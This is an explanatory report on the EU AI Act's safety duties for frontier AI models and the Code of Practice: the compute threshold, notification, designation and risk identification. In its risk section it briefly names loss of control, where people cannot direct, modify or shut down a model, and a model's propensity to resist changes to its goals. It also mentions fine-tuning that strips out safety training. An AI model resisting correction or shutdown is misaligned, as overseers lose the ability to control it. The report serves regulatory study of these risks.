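# What safety the EU requires of frontier AI models: the AI Act and its Code of Practice

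## The law, the Code and what they mean by a safe frontier model

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, the finished applications that people and companies use. One short chapter, Articles 51 to 56, deals with the general-purpose AI models that underlie many of those applications. These models, which include the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

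The Act adds safety and security duties for the most capable of these models, which most people call frontier models. The Act classifies them as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

The duties fall on the provider. The definition in Article 3, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. This applies wherever the company is based, so an American or Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU is also a provider. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises providers. Legally, any mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission itself.

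### Three layers: the Act, the guidelines and the Code

Only the Act can impose obligations on providers. Article 51 defines which models carry systemic risk, mostly by a threshold of training computation, and Article 52 requires their providers to notify the Commission. Article 53 covers every general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, all providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds safety and security duties for models with systemic risk, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to help providers meet these obligations.

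The second layer is the Commission's guidelines, which explain how the Commission reads the Act, above all whom it covers. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, gives the example of how much computation and what kinds of output make a model "general-purpose" in the AI Office's view. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission also enforces the Act, so a provider would need a good reason to read the Act differently.

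The third layer is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is only for providers of models with systemic risk. That third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the short text of Article 55 into a working method. Signatories must read it "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", so the guidance takes precedence if the two conflict.

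A company that has just trained a large new model can use the guidelines to help work out whether the Act covers the model. If it does, the Act sets out what the company must do, and the Code offers a way to do it.

### The four duties and the risks they concern

The core of the regime is Article 55(1). In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* it has four points, under which a provider must:

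- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them, together with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay";
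- (d) ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The original provision is fewer than 150 words long, and almost every important term in it is open to interpretation. It does not specify which tests reflect the state of the art, how much mitigation is enough, or what makes security adequate. A company could not run a safety programme from this text alone, and an official could not easily judge one by it, so the Code supplies the missing detail.

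Points (a) and (b) both depend on the term "systemic risk", defined in Article 3(65) of the Act. The Act treats a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A risk is systemic only if it meets several conditions together.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the condition changes as the technology advances. An ability that put a model at the frontier in 2025 may be ordinary two years later. On a natural reading, the condition also excludes harms that a weaker model could cause just as well.

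The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The Act applies this market language even to risks such as a biological attack because it is in large part internal-market law. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm that has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable", whether to people's health and safety, to security, to fundamental rights or to society at large. Because foreseeable harm is enough, a model can carry systemic risk without having harmed anyone yet.

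Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning the companies that adapt a model, build products on it and sell them. A dangerous ability in one model can turn up in thousands of products whose makers never looked for it.

A model that could guide a novice through an attack on a power grid meets all the conditions. Only very advanced models can do this, the effect on public security is foreseeable, and anyone with access to a product built on the model might be able to use that ability. A chatbot that invents train times meets none of the conditions, except possibly reach.

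The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Which other risks a provider should assess is disputed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside those four, which suggests that the AI Office does not consider the four a complete list.

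### What counts as safe enough

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how far they must reduce them. The Code sets a standard in the purpose of its first commitment, which requires providers to ensure that the systemic risks from their models are "acceptable".

The provider itself decides which systemic risks are acceptable. It sets out and justifies its acceptance criteria in its Framework, the standing document on how it handles systemic risk across its models. The criteria include risk tiers, measurable levels that the provider defines in advance, mainly by what a model can do. For each model, the provider identifies the risks, analyses them and compares the result with its criteria. It may go ahead if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it adds safeguards and repeats the process, starting with identifying the risks.

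So a signatory may lawfully release a model that has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe. It must make a reasoned case that the risk, considering both probability and severity, is below a limit it set beforehand, and that the limit is defensible. It doesn't have to show that there is no risk, which would be impossible for a capable model.

There is a decent argument for letting a company set its own standard for whether a model is safe enough. The science is young, there is no agreed number to put into law, and Samwald and colleagues concede that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". Any fixed limit would soon be out of date. An equally plain argument against it is that the company makes money when its model meets the standard it set. Two signatories could also set different standards and both follow the Code, provided that each can justify its own.

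The Code places some checks on the provider. Its Framework must be state of the art, which in the Code means at the forefront of research and practice, not merely on par with competitors. The provider must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework. Whether these checks are enough depends on whether the AI Office is prepared to tell a company that it has set the wrong limit for acceptable risk.

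### The ten commitments and how to read them

The chapter has ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures" under it. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu paraphrases much of the chapter in plainer language. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes the four roles that a provider has to fill under Commitment 8.

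| No. | Commitment | What the signatory undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a standing document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risks |
| 2 | Risk identification | Work out which systemic risks the model could pose, always including the four specified ones, and develop scenarios for each |
| 3 | Risk analysis | Study each risk through outside information, model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates and monitoring after release |
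| 4 | Risk acceptance | Set criteria with risk tiers and safety margins, and proceed only if the risks meet them |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Add safeguards such as data filtering, refusal training and staged access |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7 | Model Reports | Explain to the AI Office before release why the model's risks are acceptable, and keep the explanation current |
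| 8 | Responsibility | Assign risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance; fund these roles and promote a healthy risk culture |
| 9 | Serious incidents | Track, document and report them within fixed deadlines |
| 10 | Documentation and transparency | Keep records, and publish summaries where this is necessary to reduce risk |

The Code's commitments are spread unevenly across the points of Article 55(1). Commitment 3 includes the model evaluations required by point (a), Commitment 6 corresponds to point (d) and Commitment 9 to point (c). Nearly all the rest elaborates on point (b), a single sentence about assessing and mitigating risk.

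Ten opening recitals guide how signatories and the AI Office should read these commitments. Under one of them, providers should assess and mitigate risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, both before and after release. This will often require at least state-of-the-art measures, unless providers can conclusively rule out the risk with something simpler. Including the period before release goes a little further than the Act does on its face. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55(1)(b) lists development among the sources of risk. One way to reconcile the two is to read the duties as beginning at market release but also covering risks that arose earlier, though the text does not say this explicitly.

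Proportionality means that the depth of assessment, and especially the detail of the paperwork, should match the size of the risk. A provider need not repeat an earlier assessment that still applies. When data are missing or poor, the precautionary principle requires the provider to extrapolate from how fast people are adopting models and where research is heading.

These principles can conflict. A provider with little evidence about a risk might call the risk small and cite proportionality to justify doing less, even though the limited evidence is itself a reason for precaution. Everyone must interpret the Code in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This favours the cautious reading in such cases, but leaves largely open how cautious a provider must be.

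### Who wrote the Code and who has signed it

Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to the Commission announcement in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Nine of the experts are named on the Safety and Security chapter. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups, each with two vice-chairs.

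The Code went through three drafts. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the final text was originally due in May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. In August, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, approved the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August, the day before the duties took effect.

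The list has since become shorter. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

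The number of signatories is a poor guide to the Code's reach on safety. The Commission says the Safety and Security chapter concerns only a small number of providers, and many of the 21 signatories may never develop a model that comes near the systemic-risk category. The chapter's reach depends on which frontier developers have signed. Most of the big American ones have, with Meta the notable exception.

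### What a signature is worth

Signing is voluntary, and the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has broken the law only if it has also failed to meet Article 55. A company that declines to sign has the same four duties, but Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

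The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. However, the Code's list of objectives warns that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could find that a company has breached Article 55 even if the company believes it has kept all ten commitments. A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give stronger protection. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers its duties. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code until the EU publishes such a standard.

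*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Omnibus amending the Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. For that reason, it removes the Commission's power to approve a code by formal implementing act. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its findings. It is clear enough that providers are meant to be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, although Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code and the recital explaining the change cites Article 54(2) where it evidently means 55(2).

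The Code may affect companies more than its legal status suggests, even those that haven't signed it. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler concludes from these requests that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the regulator, which makes Mätzler well placed to judge, but this is still one practitioner's reading. If it is right, companies that haven't signed still have to compare their own methods with the Code.

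### The dates that matter

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The article on fines did not yet apply on that date, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. In December 2026, therefore, the AI Office can enforce the full set of duties for a model released in the EU in September 2025, while the provider of a model released there in spring 2025 still has eight months to comply.

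The AI Omnibus did not change these dates or Article 55. The postponements to December 2027 and August 2028 apply to high-risk AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers.

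## Deciding whether a model is covered

A provider usually has to work out whether the safety duties will apply to a model before the model exists. The main test is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) used to train the model. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 of these operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk category.

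To be covered, a model must first be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test, which a model meets if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Narrow models, such as those that only transcribe speech or only forecast the weather, are not covered, even if they are large.

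### Estimating the compute

For most language models the estimate fits on one line. The European Commission approximates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. The six is there because the model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, count only the active parameters.

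Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Six times 200 billion times 15 trillion is 1.8 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. Smaller models trained on the same data come out lower:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| 111 billion | 15 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Almost exactly on the line |
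| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below the line |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Far below, but still general-purpose |

A provider can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would cross the threshold in about 23 days.

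Applying the formula to pre-training data alone can underestimate a model's compute, because the threshold applies to the cumulative total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the provider discards. Suppose the maker of the 70-billion-parameter model used its 200-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data, and kept only the best tenth. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model's total is then 1.03 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

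The estimate has to be accurate only to within 30%. The 200-billion-parameter model would be above the threshold even with that margin of error, since its true figure would be at least 1.26 × 10^25. But a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 may also be above the threshold. Providers below it have to keep tracking total compute during and after training, because the Commission treats anything a provider later does to its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

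### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve the computing power for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the run starts. A notification can therefore be due before there is anything to test. In it, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. Signatories must also confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It is less clear whether the other duties apply while a model is still in testing.

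Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that they will cross the threshold. They propose that providers send a fuller submission after training, because the early one contains little that helps judge risk.

A provider gains no legal advantage by not telling the Commission that its model meets the condition. The Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

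With its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, since systemic risks are by definition specific to capabilities at that level. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, data and training techniques.

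That standard is demanding, but it gets easier for weaker models to meet over time because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 should have a decent case if the model is about as good as the best of 2024. A company that uses ten times as much compute will find it harder, because the Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

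At this stage, a provider cannot cite safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. This seems right, since otherwise a company could use its safeguards to avoid the duty to show that they work.

A company with a borderline model has to start complying with the duties while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission gives the provider a chance to respond to a draft decision. If it then rejects the argument, the duties have applied all along.

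### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold is covered, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, benchmark results and market reach. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

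Designation matters most for models that reach frontier capabilities with unusually little compute. Article 51(1) already covers these models, but unless the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only a compute figure triggers the duty to notify, so their makers have little reason to report them.

Reach is the more debatable criterion. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined it for the Joint Research Centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Their study proposes the number of people using a model as a key indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A very popular but technically ordinary model could then qualify. This fits Article 51(1), which allows designation for equivalent "impact", but fits less well with the definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

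A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Modified models and open weights

Most of the thousands of companies that adapt models trained by others take on none of these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

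For the 200-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 6 × 10^24 operations, or training on 5 trillion more tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^23, less than 1% of the original compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 instead, provided that the original model carries systemic risk. A company that exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties for the modified model. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this level.

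The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026. According to newer answers from the AI Office, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a modifier's duties depend on the level of modification and on operational control. This is compatible with the guidelines, under which control over the weights (the model's trained parameters) helps determine whether the original provider or the customer modified the model.

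The test can miss someone who removes a model's safety training, because this takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Yet the removal may change the model's systemic risk far more than training on another trillion tokens of text would. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that person as a provider. But its FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifies the one-third test. The guidelines justify the test partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small ones, including the removal of safeguards.

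That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The provider of a frontier open-weight model has the same duties as the provider of a closed one. Models below the systemic-risk category can get an open-source exemption from paperwork, but releasing the weights is not enough to qualify. For example, the European Commission excludes models whose licences forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

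A company can be covered even if it stays out of the EU or keeps its model to itself. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market, in which case the customer is. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market when it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, as Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

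### What training compute catches and misses

Models tend to improve fairly steadily as developers use more compute to train them, so the threshold picks out models that are likely to be powerful. Compute is also expensive, so the threshold mostly affects rich companies, not universities and small firms. Outsiders can roughly check a company's compute figure against its chips and their running time without seeing its trade secrets. Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best measure available before deployment.

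Distillation is probably the clearest gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", and the student picks up much of the parent's ability. The European Commission lets providers leave the parent's training compute out of the student's total. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 5 trillion tokens, all generated by the 200-billion-parameter model. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 operations and generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24. The total is less than a third of the threshold, although the parent's training compute was well above it.

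The threshold also excludes the compute used to run a model after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering and can do better with more computing time, but that time doesn't add to their training compute.

Compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores, counts when it updates the model's parameters, but compute used to train a separate scoring model does not. The bigger difficulty is that a modest amount of this training can make a model much more capable. Erben and colleagues warn that the threshold would become ineffective if developers kept improving the same base models this way, though they saw no signs of this in 2025.

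Still, there is a good case for a simple compute threshold. Classifying models by capability would require a finished model, agreed tests and someone to run them. With compute, a company can tell whether its model will pass the threshold before paying to train it, and the AI Office should reach much the same answer from the same data. The threshold can be wrong about some models, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. But both corrections take up the AI Office's time, and more will be needed as the number of ordinary models above 10^25 FLOP grows.

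### How many models, and whether to move the line

Counts of the models above the threshold differ widely. Citing data from the research group Epoch AI, Tech Jacks Solutions reported 12 "notable" models in April 2026 and more than 30 models in May. Both figures are second-hand, and the April count's limit to "notable" models may explain part of the gap. Forecasts also varied widely, with Erben and colleagues' figures for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranging from 25 to 2,007 models.

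In a statement published with the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update it, make it quick to contest the presumption, or explore criteria based on capabilities.

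Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The 200-billion-parameter model would then fall below the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 1.1 trillion active parameters to exceed it. Their study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre (2025) published to inform how the Commission classifies models, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

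Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Erben and colleagues still favour raising it, because training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year and a lower threshold would cover many old models. Raising it is reasonable if the aim is to follow the frontier, but designation would become more important because a larger number of distilled and efficient models would fall below the threshold.

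Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the AI Omnibus (European Commission, *Article 51*).

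## Identifying the risks a model could pose

Once a provider knows the safety duties apply to its model, it has to decide which harms to look into. Every later step depends on this decision, because signatories analyse and mitigate only the systemic risks they have identified. A provider that leaves a risk off its list does not have to run full evaluations for that risk or show that it is acceptable.

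Commitment 2 of the Code requires a provider to list the systemic risks its model could pose. The list must include the four risks the Code specifies, and the provider has to find any others through a structured search. The provider then develops scenarios for each risk on the list, describing how the harm could come about.

### The four specified risks

In Appendix 1 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues define each of the four by the harm that a provider has to look for.

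The CBRN risk is that a model enables a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident. A model contributes to this risk if it makes such weapons or materials significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, obtain or use, or if it significantly increases the potential damage. A provider therefore has to consider how its model could help experts as well as novices. Because the risk includes accidents, it can also come from users who mean no harm.

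Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might do this by finding vulnerabilities automatically or by letting a small group attack many targets at once. Helping someone break into one person's email account wouldn't count, though it would be a crime in most places.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues linked this risk to the safety or security threats that might follow. The final definition drops that link, so a provider can't dismiss the risk by arguing that a model outside human control would probably cause no serious harm.

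Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers do or believe, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition covers a model that could mislead a defence minister or shift a million votes, but not a chatbot that talks one customer into overpaying for a product. The Code gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

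A signatory can't skip any of the four risks, even if its model seems obviously harmless in that respect, but it may be able to reach that conclusion with fairly little work.

### Searching for other risks

The provider first lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These five types of risk come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. When making the list, the provider must take into account general research, what it knows about its own model and similar ones (including incidents and near misses), and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

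The Code also gives examples of risks that signatories "will draw upon". Some, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and child sexual abuse material, are familiar from other EU laws. The examples also include risks to public mental health and non-human welfare, and the concentration of power, which are less common in regulatory documents.

The provider then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk and decides whether it is systemic. Three characteristics from the Act's definition are essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it affects the market, and it can spread at scale.

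Another six characteristics are "contributing":

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code doesn't specify how many of these a risk must have. On a natural reading, a risk needs none of them, and they mainly help with borderline cases.

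Discrimination in hiring shows how hard the essential characteristics can be to apply. Suppose employers across the EU use a new frontier model to shortlist job applicants, and the model gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names. The harm to fundamental rights is foreseeable and could be large, and the same bias could appear in every recruitment product that uses the model. It is less clear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Weaker models can be biased too, which suggests that it isn't. But employers might hand over the whole decision only to a model good enough to read every application and interview the candidates, in which case the scale of the harm does depend on advanced capabilities.

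Under the Code, providers should resolve doubts in good faith, in light of the definition of systemic risk and the probability and severity of the harm, but two careful providers could still reach opposite answers.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

To judge a risk, a provider also has to know where it could come from. Samwald and colleagues distinguish between a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its configuration and surroundings allow it to do). They list 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors, and providers are expected to consider sources of risk that aren't listed.

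For example, a company might use a model to help run its computer network. The model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities is a capability, any tendency to resist changes to its goals is a propensity, and the administrator password the company has given it is an affordance. The skill is of little use without access to a network, and a model with both skill and access may only ever repair the faults it finds. The provider should therefore worry about the combination of all three.

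A capability is therefore not a risk in itself. The third draft made this point explicitly, noting that many of the listed capabilities also matter for beneficial uses. The distinction also helps in choosing remedies, because the company can revoke a password in a minute but may need to train the model further to change what it tends to do.

### Writing a scenario

The final Code requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and level of detail to the provider. The third draft was more specific, and its requirements are still a sensible minimum. It required at least one scenario per risk, describing the pathway to harm and the sources of the risk, and providers had to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use.

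A scenario for cyber offence might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal gang with money and a few competent hackers, but nobody who can discover new vulnerabilities |
| What the model adds | It finds unknown weaknesses in widely used software, turns them into working attacks and pursues many targets at once |
| Target | Hospital networks in several member states |
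| Harm | Hospitals lose access to patient records and have to turn away emergency cases for days |
| Where evidence could decide | Whether the model can break into a realistic test network with no more help than the gang could give it |

The last row gives the provider a way to test the scenario. If the model keeps failing even with good tools and plenty of attempts, the scenario loses the step that the rest depends on. The provider would also have good reason to give the risk less weight if the gang could get the same help from an older model. If the model succeeds in the test network, the provider can no longer treat the scenario as far-fetched. It would still have to consider how likely the remaining steps are, since the gang would need to get past the model's safeguards and the hospitals' own defences.

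The choice of actor also affects the tests. Under the Code, evaluators must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the scenario could. This requirement is less demanding for a provider that considers only amateurs with few resources than for one that considers a well-funded gang.

### From five mandatory risks to four

The drafters revised the mandatory list several times. Their first draft treated automated AI research and development as a systemic risk in its own right. ACM Europe TPC (2024), a technology policy committee of the computing society ACM, asked for its removal, arguing that the drafters should not see faster AI development as harmful to European science. The second draft included it under a broader risk, loss of human oversight. The final text lists it only as a possible source of risk.

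The European Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024. The table shows what happened to the list from then on.

| Version | Mandatory risks | Treatment of other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, large-scale harmful manipulation, loss of human oversight, large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories commit to considering a list of additional risks |
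| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | A list "for potential consideration"; signatories add risks that are reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four, with revised definitions | Signatories search across the five types and test each candidate |

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues explained how they chose the five risks. Besides the Act's definition and the nature of each risk, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised it, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. They included discrimination because a biased model might make high-stakes decisions about many people, or pass its bias on to many other products.

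The chairs were evidently unsure about including discrimination, because they raised the possibility of removing it from the list in their feedback form. Model providers agreed in a joint submission, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They argued that discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and that it depends heavily on how a customer deploys the model and is therefore especially difficult to measure in the model itself. The third draft dropped discrimination from the list.

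### The objection that the list was too broad or speculative

After that success, industry made the same argument about manipulation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, repeated much of the wording about discrimination and proposed that providers be encouraged, rather than required, to consider the risk of harmful manipulation. It added that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques.

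This time the drafters kept the risk but rewrote its definition. The third draft described a person making a harmful decision that they would not otherwise have made, and referred to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. The final definition drops that reference and focuses on whether a model significantly enhances the ability to persuade, deceive or target people. This is easier to examine in a model before anyone builds a product on it. It is also a principled reason for treating the two risks differently, since a more capable model is likely to be more persuasive but not necessarily more biased.

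Others considered the list too speculative. Before the drafting began in earnest, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, urged the AI Office to separate actual risks from speculative ones. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, still objected to the mandatory risks when it commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

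The Code's drafters justify including risks that have not yet caused harm by appealing to the precautionary principle in its recitals, under which missing data is no reason to leave a risk out. They also wanted the Code to suit the next generation of models, and a list confined to past harms would always have lagged behind. Waiting for a disaster as proof would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk, especially for CBRN and cyber offence. The objection that such risks are speculative is stronger where a provider can't say what evidence would count against a scenario.

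### The objection over fundamental rights

The removal of discrimination from the list of mandatory risks caused a bigger row. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas and six other negotiators of the AI Act told Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that the third draft had made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy entirely voluntary. They wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal in which Parliament and the member states settled the law.

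Critics argued that the Code's drafters had confused which models the Act covers with which risks providers must assess. A model can be covered because of its high-impact capabilities or its reach. Once it is covered, the provider has to assess all the systemic risks it may pose, including those to fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, cites Recital 110 of the Act, which gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk.

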